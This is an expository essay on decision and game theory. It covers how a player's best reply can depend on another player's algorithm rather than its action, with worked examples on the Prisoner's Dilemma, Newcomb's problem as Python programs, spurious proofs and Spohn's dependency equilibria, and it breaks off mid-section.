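# When one player's choice depends on another player's algorithm rather than its action

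## What does it mean to depend on another player's algorithm rather than on its action?

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Most of the theory treats those choices as actions, such as a price, a vote, or a move on a board. Sometimes, though, a player can also learn or infer how another player chooses its action, and can base its own choice on that. For example, a company may read a rival's bylaws before negotiating with it, and a program may receive another program's source code as input.

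In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each of them, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player wants an outcome, whether for selfish or unselfish reasons. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given the other players' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

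The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) retells. Two robbers sit in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other robber) and confessing as defecting. Only the order of the payoffs matters for the dilemma, but numbers make it easier to follow, and those in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* are common ones. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

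| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two play once, at the same time, without talking. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in either case, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

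This argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. But it compares Row's two actions "whatever Column does", that is, with Column's action held fixed. If Column would have acted differently had Row chosen otherwise, Row may not be choosing between 5 and 3.

### Action, policy and algorithm

An action is the move a player makes. A policy is the full table of what the player would do in each circumstance, including those that never arise. An algorithm, or program, is the procedure that produces the policy.

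In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose action can vary with the other's has four possible policies: cooperate regardless, defect regardless, imitate the other's action, or do the opposite. The possible algorithms have no such short list, because any number of programs can implement the same policy. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, relies on this difference between policies and algorithms. In one of its examples, a predictor's program computes the same output as an agent's, although their code need not look alike.

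Here is a program that responds to an action:

```
def respond_to_action(their_action):
    if their_action == "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

It needs an action to look at, so it has to move second. The next program responds to a policy. Its input is a table with one entry for each action that the program itself might take:

```
def respond_to_policy(their_table):
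    if (their_table["cooperate"] == "cooperate"
            and their_table["defect"] == "defect"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

One rule is to cooperate only with imitators, meaning players who would cooperate in return and would defect otherwise, and to defect against everyone else. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours this rule, which he calls "reciprocal cooperation".

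A response to an algorithm takes the code itself as input:

```
def respond_to_algorithm(their_code):
    if len(their_code) < 500:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The rule is crude, but it shows what the table leaves out. Adding a thousand lines that do nothing to a short imitating program changes the reply it gets, even though its policy stays the same, because the rule depends on the program's length.

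Most cases that interest theorists are less arbitrary than this. A player usually wants the code to find out what the other will do, and the table would serve equally well. But a table does not always settle what happens. If both players imitate each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the two tables, and the tables don't determine which one occurs. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no outcome fits both tables.

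The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways around this. Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such strategies systematically, built a strict hierarchy of games. At each new level, one player chooses a function that assigns an action to each strategy the other player had on the level below. Two levels above the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium appears in which both players get 3. One player imitates, and the other follows the rule in `respond_to_policy`, cooperating with imitators and defecting against everyone else.

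Danielson drops the hierarchy and treats a strategy as a computer program that other programs can read and run. The outcome when an imitator meets an opposite then depends on the two programs' code, and they may well loop forever without making a move. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* also uses both approaches. One of its characters first chooses among four "tactics", each a list of responses to what the other character might do. The post then turns both characters into programs that receive each other's source code. Armstrong concedes that these programs, as written, may loop forever against other opponents.

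There is a further reason to go down to the level of the program. A policy of imitating, if it is only something a player intends, invites the question that the encyclopedia asks of Howard's games: why expect the player to carry out the intention when it would gain by ignoring it? A program that runs as written leaves no such moment of reconsideration. (Whether a given player really is like that is another matter.)

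### Two opponents with the same record

Suppose that Row is about to play once, and that the opponent will be one of these two programs:

```
def X(row_program):
    return "cooperate"

def Y(row_program):
    if will_cooperate(row_program):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The function `will_cooperate` stands for any way of finding out what Row will do, such as running Row's program or proving something about it. For the moment, let it be infallible. The payoff matrix is the one above in both cases, yet Row's prospects differ:

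| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | X cooperates, Row gets 3 | Y cooperates, Row gets 3 |
| Row defects | X cooperates, Row gets 5 | Y defects, Row gets 1 |

Row's best reply to X is to defect, which gets it 5 instead of 3, and its best reply to Y is to cooperate, which gets it 3 instead of 1.

Row may have only a record of past play instead of the code. If X and Y have each met a hundred cooperators, both records show a hundred acts of cooperation. Any rule that picks Row's reply from the record alone must pick the same reply for both opponents, so Row earns 2 points less than it could have against one of them. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. If Row assigns probability q to facing Y, cooperating earns 3 for certain and defecting earns 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, on average, so cooperating is better when q exceeds one half. The record doesn't change q,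 because X and Y were equally certain to produce it.

A record that includes a game against a defector would distinguish X from Y, since X cooperates in that game and Y defects. In principle, then, Row could tell them apart with more data, without inspecting either algorithm. X and Y differ in policy, and a record covering every possible circumstance would be the policy. But such records are hard to get, because they include a game against a defector only if some player has actually defected.

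Tit for Tat won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other over many rounds. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Because it responds only to moves, it plays the same way against every strategy that never defects first, cooperating in every round. It therefore passes up the extra points it could take by defecting against an unconditional cooperator.

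A later competitor, Li, found that three well-chosen moves, starting with a defection, were enough to identify any one of a set of familiar strategies. But one of those strategies, GRIM, never cooperates again after a single defection, so Li's program instead played Tit for Tat for the first six rounds. This test risked less but was less accurate, and the program won its tournament only because Li had correctly guessed that few unconditional cooperators would enter. Row cannot run even this kind of test in a game it plays only once.

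A player that reads its opponent's program avoids this loss. Danielson wrote a working approximation of reciprocal cooperation, which gets 5 against unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with copies of itself. A rival rule, "constrained maximization", advocated by the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return, so it gets only 3 against unconditional cooperators. X, an unconditional cooperator, therefore gets 3 against constrained maximization but 0 against reciprocal cooperation, which recognises and exploits it. Reciprocal cooperation can't exploit Y in this way, because Y would respond to defection by defecting.

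Cooperating can still be Row's better choice if Y sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose Y reads Row correctly with probability r, whichever way Row chooses. If Row cooperates, it gets 3r on average, because a misreading leaves it with 0. If Row defects, it gets r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating is therefore better when r is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Gauthier calls players "transparent" if their intentions are completely visible. Nobody thinks that people are transparent, but they may be translucent, meaning that others often predict them correctly, and with these payoffs that could be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

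### Moving second and playing again

Y differs from the second player in an ordinary sequential game, who sees the first player's move and responds to it. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who would both profit from helping each other. With the payoffs above, a farmer who has received help gets 5 by refusing to return it and 3 by returning it. The other farmer foresees this and does not help, so each gets 1, even though the farmer who moves second can respond to the first farmer's action.

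Writing out the second farmer's policies makes the comparison with Y more exact. The payoffs of the farmer who moves first come first:

| | Cooperate regardless | Defect regardless | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First farmer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

The "imitate" column gives the first farmer the same choice between 3 and 1 that Y gives Row. But "imitate" is not part of any equilibrium, because a second farmer who expects help does better by switching to "defect regardless". In the only equilibrium, the first farmer defects and the second defects regardless. Unlike Y, the second farmer has no policy that is already in place when the first farmer moves and that the first farmer can find out about. Y also doesn't need to see Row's move. The two can act at the same time in separate rooms, and Row's choice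 can depend on Y's program while Y's choice depends on Row's program. In sequential play, a player can respond only to moves that have already been made.

Repetition gives a player a different reason to cooperate. In a repeated game, a player responds to past moves and cooperates now so that the other will treat it well later. Let p be the probability that another round follows each round. Steady cooperation with Tit for Tat then has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − p). The deviation that is hardest to deter is alternating between defection and cooperation, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected payoff of 5/(1 − p²). Cooperation does at least as well only if p is 2/3 or more. As p falls to zero, the game becomes a single Prisoner's Dilemma and the reason to cooperate with Tit for Tat disappears, while the reason to cooperate with Y does not depend on p.

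Nesov stated the general idea in 2010, in a forum exchange about what the word "blackmail" means. He wrote that how one agent decides generally depends on the algorithm that defines the other agent's action, and not just on which action it is. He soon retracted the comment and marked it "likely wrong", because he no longer saw the error he had alleged in the other participant's proposal. The idea doesn't depend on that error. X and Y show that a best reply *can* depend on more than the other player's action, though not that it generally does. The old argument for defecting still holds against an opponent that defects regardless.

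The formulation does not specify how such dependence works, which in the example is determined by the contents of `will_cooperate`. Nesov also held that restating a problem cannot remove such dependences, even ones that the statement never mentions. This claim is stronger and not obvious, since a theorist could fold Y's behaviour into the payoffs and give Row a plain choice between 3 and 1, with no second player. The original exchange was about threats. The target of a threat hears an announcement, much as Row reads a record, and has to decide whether to comply. Two threateners may make the same announcement even though only one of them would have kept quiet if it had expected a refusal.

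## Does rewriting a game remove the dependence between the players?

A theorist can remove Y from the problem by including Y's behaviour in the payoffs, but it is less clear that this also removes the dependence between Y and Row. Nesov's essay *Controlling Constant Programs* considers this question for a single agent and a predictor, and the argument applies to two players with few changes.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

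Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, offers an agent two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000, and box 2 contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box 2. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in box 2 only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Whatever box 2 contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box 2. Yet if the predictor is reliable, agents that take only box 2 get $1,000,000, while agents that take both get $1,000.

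Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the problem as a short program. In the Python version below, `agent()` returns 1 to take box 2 alone and 2 to take both:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program `world()` calls `agent()` once for the prediction and once for the choice. It takes no input, so its code alone determines what it returns. Nesov calls such a program constant. `agent()` is constant too, so anyone can replace the calls to it, which may look like inputs, with its code. `world()` then contains nothing that looks like a variable for the agent to set.

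Nesov then changes the predictor:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `agent2()` always returns the same number as `agent()`, but its code may look entirely different. An agent that searches `world2()` for its own name, or for part of its own code, finds a match only in the last line. It will conclude that it controls which boxes it takes but has no influence on the prediction.

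The third version makes this mistake more tempting, because the world now receives the agent's choice as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

An agent might read this function as a table of what it can get:

| | `agent2()` returns 1 | `agent2()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (box 2 alone) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
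| Action 2 (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Action 2 pays $1,000 more in either column, so an agent that considers only the displayed parameter takes both boxes. But `agent2()` returns whatever `agent()` returns, so box 2 is then empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that returns 1 gets $1,000,000. The $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes never occur because they require the two programs to return different actions.

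Nesov's name for this error is explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to plug the parameter back in:

```
def world3_prime():
    return world3(agent())
```

Substituting the body of `world3()` turns this into `world2()`, so the two pose the same problem. The agent then has to work out every dependence from the definitions of the agent and the world, without giving special weight to the one written explicitly. Nesov calls the influence found this way ambient control, because it can operate wherever something computes the agent's decision. In the discussion under the essay, he adds that even the last call to `agent()` can be replaced with a third equivalent program, `agent3()`. The world then no longer mentions the agent, but the agent's decision still determines the result.

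Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both boxes is rational in a version with transparent boxes, since it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most of those who do so leave with only $1,000. The theory he criticises, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, judges a way of choosing by how well the agents that use it fare. The dispute is about what makes a choice rational, not about whether `world3_prime()` returns 1,000 if `agent()` returns 2 and 1,000,000 if it returns 1.

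### Choosing inside a program that has no inputs

Nesov argues that the agent still has something to decide even if `world2()` has no inputs and its output is already settled. The agent can have the full code of `world2()` and still not know its output. It also doesn't know whether some statements about its own decision, such as `agent() == 1`, are true. It usually can't deduce these in advance, but it can make them true. Once it has proved that `world2()` returns a million if `agent()` returns 1, it can make `world2()` return a million by returning 1.

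Slepnev turned this into a procedure. The agent searches, up to a fixed length, for proofs of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns A, then `world()` returns U". It picks the proved statement with the largest U and returns the corresponding A. For `world()` the proofs are short and don't require the agent's code. For `world2()` the agent must also prove that `agent2()` returns the same number as `agent()`. It then has this pair:

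```
agent() == 1  ⇒  world2() == 1000000
agent() == 2  ⇒  world2() == 1000
```

Nesov calls the pair a "moral argument" for returning 1, meaning a proven statement that justifies an action.

The arrow is weaker than an ordinary "if", because a statement that uses it is true whenever the part before the arrow is false. The agent will return 1, so `agent() == 2` is false, and the second line would still be true with a billion in place of 1,000. Why doesn't the agent prove that version too?

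Suppose the agent could prove both that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and that returning 2 leads to 2,000. Because `world2()` returns only one number, returning 2 would imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything, including that returning 2 leads to a billion. Given enough room in its search, the agent would find that proof and return 2. It would not get a billion, so it would have proved a falsehood in the arithmetic it reasons in. If that arithmetic is sound, this never happens. Each option therefore looks to the agent like a coherent world with a definite outcome, although only one of them is logically possible. The agent can't use this argument to discover that the others are impossible, because, according to a comment under Slepnev's post, it would first have to prove that its own reasoning is consistent, which it can't do.

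Both writers built on Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory. Dai imagines a decision algorithm S that has to choose an output, and asks what follows if it returns one output instead of another. In Dai's terms, the choice has computational consequences for programs that call S. It also has logical consequences for programs that never call S but call something equivalent to it, or something more loosely related, such as a routine that returns only the first bit of S's output. The prediction in `world()` is therefore a computational consequence of the agent's choice, and the prediction in `world2()` is a logical one. Dai left finding such consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", which estimates how likely each of them is. Slepnev's proof search finds them in worlds simple enough for proofs.

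The word "updateless" refers to which beliefs are used to judge an agent. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. In Dai's example, an agent starts with $100 and a coin is tossed. If the coin lands heads, a predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. With an accurate predictor, an agent that would pay ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average. An agent that would refuse always keeps its $100. Once the coin has landed heads, the only listed consequence of paying is losing $100. The gain comes only if the coin lands tails, because the predictor's payment then depends on what it predicts the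 agent would do after heads.

### When a valid proof leads to the worse choice

Slepnev's procedure guarantees that the statement the agent acts on comes true, but not that the statements about the other options describe what would have happened. Suppose that one action yields 5 and another yields 10, but the agent first finds a proof that taking the 10 would yield 0. It takes the 5. Because it doesn't take the 10, the statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is vacuously true, and the proof contains no error. Such statements are called spurious counterfactuals.

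Such proofs can exist because of Löb's theorem, a result about statements that would be true if they were provable. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the danger to what the agent knows about the order in which it searches for proofs. The derivation works only if the agent knows enough about that order to conclude that, if a proof of "taking the 10 yields 0" exists, it will find that proof before the correct one.

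*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a case where a separate program supplies the proof. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the recommended action. The supplier searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the first half of the statement true and the second half vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10. This can happen even without a malicious supplier. If the world must do a long calculation before paying the 10, the natural proof becomes longer, but the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't need to include that calculation. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious one.

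Nesov proposed a patch known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will *not* take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. This would make the proof wrong, so sound arithmetic contains no such proof, and the agent can't derive vacuous statements about an action by proving that it won't take it.

Benson-Tilsen showed that one class of simple agents needs something like Nesov's patch to guarantee the best action. These agents can check whether any given statement has a proof, and they go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. To guarantee the best action, the order must start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any the world could give. An agent that proved it would not take some action would then immediately assign that action the highest payoff, much as it would under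 Nesov's patch. The paper calls this remedy unappealing, since the agent undermines its own self-knowledge and might delete the clause if it could edit its code. The patch also doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

Spurious proofs are a serious problem for proof search as a method of choosing, but they don't show that the dependence is missing from the definitions. In the world that pays 5 or 10, the payoff depends explicitly on the action, and the agent still makes the wrong choice.

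### Four ways to rewrite a game between two players

Now put a second player in the predictor's place. Let `row()` and `column()` be constant programs that return "cooperate" or "defect", and let `payoff()` look up Row's number in the Prisoner's Dilemma table:

```
def row_result():
    return payoff(row(), column())
```

Suppose the two programs have different code but always return the same action. Row can then prove that it gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The players need not be alike in other respects. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* distinguishes a person from the person's decision algorithm, a much smaller fragment that appears in many more places. X and Y from the earlier example also fit this form. Plugging Row's program into Y leaves a constant program whose output matches Row's, while plugging it into X leaves one that always cooperates.

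Slepnev warns that his method explains only what an agent could do itself. An agent that reasons this way about what another agent could do "will fail miserably". One reason is that it may be able to prove what the other agent does, which makes any statement about what would happen if the other agent chose differently vacuously true.

A theorist can rewrite Row's problem as `payoff(action, column())`, which makes Row's action a parameter and so repeats the move from `world2()` to `world3()`. Defecting again appears to dominate cooperating. But `column()` hasn't changed, and its output still matches Row's. A Row that considers only the parameter will miss this dependence, defect, and get 1.

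**The payoff matrix.** The matrix leaves out the programs altogether, and its numbers are equally correct for X, for Y and for a program that always matches Row. Against the matching program, two of the four cells never occur, but the matrix doesn't contain the definitions from which this follows. The argument for defecting adds the assumption that Column's action stays fixed. This is true of X. It is false of Y, and a theorist who assumes it has put a different player in Y's place. (Some would make independence part of the definition of a game, which is a further dispute.)

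Folding Y into the payoffs avoids that mistake. Row's options are then worth 3 and 1, Row picks the 3, and the ambient dependence has become explicit. But writing down those two numbers requires already knowing how Y responds. The same repair works in Newcomb's problem. A function that used `action` both to make the prediction and to take the boxes would lead the agent to leave box 1 behind. So a parameter does no harm if it appears everywhere the decision has an effect. However, the folded table no longer includes Y as a player with payoffs and options, and it doesn't show what Row would get against anyone else.

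Column may make a conditional announcement, such as that it will cooperate if Row cooperates and defect if Row defects. Row is then told how Column's action will depend on its own, and again has a choice between 3 and 1. The announcement helps Row only if Column's program does what Column announced. Hume's second farmer, for example, could have promised to help if he was helped first, and then not done so.

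Column's program also determines whether it makes an announcement in the first place, and this too may depend on Row. Here is a speaker that talks only to those it expects to do C:

```
def speaker(target_program):
    if would_do_C(target_program):
        return "A if you do C, B if you do D"
    return "nothing"
```

Suppose the target loses 10 by doing C, 50 from B, and nothing if the speaker stays silent. A target that hears the announcement compares 10 with 50 and does C. But if the speaker predicts correctly, a target whose program would do D never hears the announcement and loses nothing. If another speaker made the same announcement to everyone and always carried it out, a target that does D would lose 50. The target compares 10 with 50 in both cases because the announcement shows how the speaker's reply depends on the target's action, but not how the announcement itself depends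 on the target's program.

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input. The payoff table has a row or column for every program, and each cell contains the payoffs from running that pair of programs. Nigel Howard's hierarchy of metagames (1971) does something similar with policies instead of code, and its lower levels are small enough to count. One level above the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Column chooses among its four policies. At the next level, Row's strategy specifies a reply to each of those policies, so Row has 2⁴, or 16, strategies and the table has 64 cells.

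With the payoffs used here, three of the 64 cells are Nash equilibria. The first is the pairing already described, an imitator with Danielson's reciprocal cooperation. The second pairs an imitator with Gauthier's constrained maximization, which also gets 3. In the third, Column always defects, Row defects against every policy, and each gets 1.

This rewriting makes mutual cooperation an ordinary equilibrium, because the strategies now contain the dependence between the actions. But the rewritten game is again a table in which each side chooses while the other's choice stays fixed. The choices are now made by whoever selects the strategies, and those choices may also be linked.

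A comment under Dai's post describes a case of this kind. A powerful being asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs will face several tests, ending with a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, with their code hidden. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. The commenter thinks that two people playing the dilemma directly could rationally defect. If so, they should also write defection into their AIs, even as an exception to how the AIs otherwise decide. A follow-up comment proposes an algorithm that needs no exceptions because it does what its creator would want. A reply nicknames it "pass the buck" decision theory.

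Moving the choice from the players to the designers who submit them removes the dependence only if the designers choose independently. Suppose both designers learned from the same teacher and reason in the same way about what to submit. Written as programs, `designer_row()` and `designer_column()` then have the same output. Either both submit a cooperator and get 3, or both submit a defector and get 1, as in the game between matching programs. Letting the designers submit procedures for designing programs would only move the dependence up another level. The regress ends at any level where the choosers are independent, but that depends on the choosers themselves, and enlarging the set of strategies can't establish it.

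### Is the dependence only missing from the specification?

A critic may object that these examples only show careless modelling, because the call to `agent2()` is a hidden parameter. On this view, a careful modeller would pass the agent's strategy to the world as an input, use that input wherever the strategy matters, and forbid every other reference to the agent. The dependence would then be explicit, with no ambient dependence left to discover.

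The critic is right that a full specification already includes the dependence. The code of `agent()` and `world2()` implies that the prediction matches the choice. But the ban on other references is hard to enforce. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename every symbol, scramble the result and hide it inside the world program. A compiler would find no forbidden reference, but the world would still depend on what the agent decides.

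No general procedure can check for this, because none can decide whether two arbitrary programs have the same output. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M, ignores the result and returns 1. Its output matches that of a program that always returns 1 exactly when M eventually stops. A procedure that could compare the outputs of any two programs could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

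If both programs take no input and are certain to stop, an outside observer can run them and compare their outputs. The agent can't use this method on itself, because a program that ran its own code to find out what it will return would call itself forever. If the players respond to an unlimited range of inputs, no general procedure can decide whether they have the same policy, even when every run stops.

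Particular pairs of programs are often easy to compare, and an agent may need only those comparisons. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), a forum post on causal and updateless agents, gives its agent a "correlator", a module that searches for proofs, up to a set length, that two pieces of code return the same result. It will find some links between programs and miss others. Completing the specification is good advice, but the modeller has to find the links before writing them in.

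What counts as keeping a player the same also matters. Suppose the matching programs, `row()` and `column()`, both cooperate. Replacing the call to `column()` with its value, "cooperate", leaves `row_result()` at 3. But Row can now prove that it would get 5 by defecting, because its opponent has become X. A reply under Slepnev's post makes the general point that how a program defines its output matters, not which value the output has.

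The claim that rewriting cannot remove a dependence is defensible if the players are particular algorithms, because their definitions then determine how their choices depend on one another. A rewriting can hide that dependence, but it can remove it only by changing the players. Put this way, the claim is close to true by definition, and it doesn't imply that every pair of players is linked. X, for example, cooperates regardless of the other player, however the game is written. But a modeller who assumes that two players choose independently needs a reason drawn from the players themselves. It isn't enough that the problem statement mentions no link.

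## Can game theory describe choices that are linked although neither causes the other?

Game theorists usually treat two players' choices as independent because of how they define a game. In a normal-form game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players, Row and Column, each choose once without seeing the other's choice. Neither choice can cause the other, so Row should compare its own actions while holding Column's fixed. If Column could see Row's move, or if they could sign a binding contract, the payoff matrix would be the wrong model and the theorist should write down a different game. On this view, the Prisoner's Dilemma contains no paradox, because Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does, and anyone who argues for cooperating must have changed the game.

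The economist Ken Binmore has defended this position for decades. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that his mother used to ask, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" The orthodox answer is that everybody won't behave like that just because one child does.

A more sophisticated relative of her question concerns identical twins. According to this argument, two equally rational players in the same position will reason their way to the same action, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and both players should cooperate. Binmore regards attempts of this sort to refute the standard analysis as fallacies. On the orthodox view, the twins argument runs in the wrong order. A theorist learns that rational players act alike only after working out what a rational player does, so this fact can't limit Row's options beforehand. If a rational player defects, both twins defect, which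 is consistent with their being identical.

This seems right for two people who share a standard of rationality. It is less convincing for `row()` and `column()`, the two programs that always return the same action as each other, because their definitions rule out the mismatched outcomes without any theory of rationality. An orthodox theorist could answer that two such programs amount to one player choosing once, which isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. That may be right, but then the payoff matrix alone doesn't determine which problem Row faces.

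### Dispositions that others can see

Gauthier wanted to justify cooperation between players who aren't copies of each other. He proposed the constrained maximiser, a player that cooperates with anyone who would do the same. MacIntosh outlines the argument for being one in *Two Gauthiers?*. A player choosing which disposition to acquire does best in practice with this one, because similar players will cooperate with it. Once the player has the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even where defecting would give a higher payoff.

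In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) attacks the assumption that others can see a player's disposition. He calls it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and traces the idea back past Gauthier to Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it. He adds that any newspaper contains innumerable accounts of successful deceit. We should expect deceit because a player who only looks like a constrained maximiser gets 5 against a real one, which gets 0. But this objection is about judging people by their faces, so it has much less force against a program whose code the opponent can read.

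In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit (2001) objects to the view that a disposition worth acquiring always justifies the acts it leads to. His objection applies even to players who can read each other perfectly. He imagines two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, whose only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Acquiring that disposition is a good choice. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up over a coconut, and the other ignores the threat, knowing that both will die. On the view Parfit rejects, ignoring the threat would be rational. Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later revised his view.

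Somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore thinks the game reminds them of repeated dealings in everyday life, where others punish defectors, so they cooperate out of habit. Cooperation fades when subjects keep playing against new opponents. Two independent surveys of experiments on contributing to a public good, which pose a similar dilemma, found that 90 per cent of subjects ended up contributing nothing. These results suggest that strangers' choices are not strongly linked, or that people don't act on such links. They don't show what two players should do if they have good reason to believe their choices are linked.

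### Correlation without causation

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn accepts that neither player's choice causes the other's, but he denies that the choices must therefore be probabilistically independent, meaning that one would carry no information about the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, applies the same idea to the two robbers, who have committed many crimes together and had plenty of occasions to shape each other's beliefs before the police separated them.

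A defender of orthodoxy can reply that, in a causal model, a decision sets the action from outside. This cuts the action off from everything that would otherwise have caused it, including any cause it shares with the other player's action. Spohn and colleagues answer that decision theory itself explains an action by the agent's beliefs and desires. Those are causes of the action, and two players' beliefs and desires may well have influenced each other earlier.

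Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, admits that he first had the idea in 1982 and dismissed it as nonsense. It seemed to require a causal loop, with each action influencing the other. He resolves this by arguing that deleting a variable from a causal model can make a common cause look like direct influence. If the model omits the players' states of mind, each action appears to affect the other.

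To turn this into an equilibrium concept, let p be a probability distribution over the outcomes that both players accept. Row can use p to work out how likely Column is to cooperate if Row cooperates, and how likely if Row defects. The conditional expected payoff of an action *a* uses the probabilities that go with that action:

```
E(a) = Σ_b  u(a, b) · p(b | a)
```

In a dependency equilibrium, every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. If the players' choices are probabilistically independent, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

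Suppose p assigns 99 per cent to mutual cooperation and 1 per cent to mutual defection. If Row cooperates, Column is certain to cooperate too, and Row gets 3. If Row defects, Column is certain to defect, and Row gets 1. This distribution isn't an equilibrium because it gives some probability to defection, which has the lower payoff. As that 1 per cent shrinks to zero, the distribution approaches certain mutual cooperation, which is the equilibrium. Spohn needs the limit because p(b | defect) is undefined when defection has probability zero.

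His 2003 definition also requires every outcome to have positive probability in the distributions that converge to the equilibrium. Giving mutual defection probability ε and each mismatched outcome probability ε² meets that requirement. The expected payoff from defecting is then (1 + 5ε)/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0, while the expected payoff from cooperating approaches 3.

Other distributions satisfy the definition without a limit. Here is one for the same payoffs:

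| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Row defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Each player expects the other to match its action with probability 5/7. Cooperating gets 3 × 5/7, or 15/7, and defecting gets 5 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7, which is also 15/7. (A Y that read Row correctly with probability 5/7 left Row indifferent in the same way.)

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept permits cooperation but doesn't predict it. Cooperation would follow if players also had to pick an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. Spohn and colleagues leave open how to choose among equilibria in general, and they concede that this problem looks more pressing for their concept than for Nash's. Some of the equilibria are very strange. In one game, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing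 if they choose differently. They can be in a dependency equilibrium in which they are certain to choose differently, because each believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever it does itself.

### Correlated equilibrium and the charge of magical thinking

Spohn's equilibrium is easy to confuse with the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann had already introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome at random and tells each player only its own action in that outcome. For example, two players might get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mediator draws with equal probability from the three outcomes in which at least one player yields.

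A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so yielding has an expected payoff of 4 and standing firm 3.5. A player who hears "stand firm" knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by obeying but would get only 6 by yielding. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5, more than the 14/3 each would average in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium.

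A player who disobeys doesn't change what the other has heard. The two definitions therefore differ in how they evaluate an alternative action *a′*, and in symbols the difference is a single prime mark:

```
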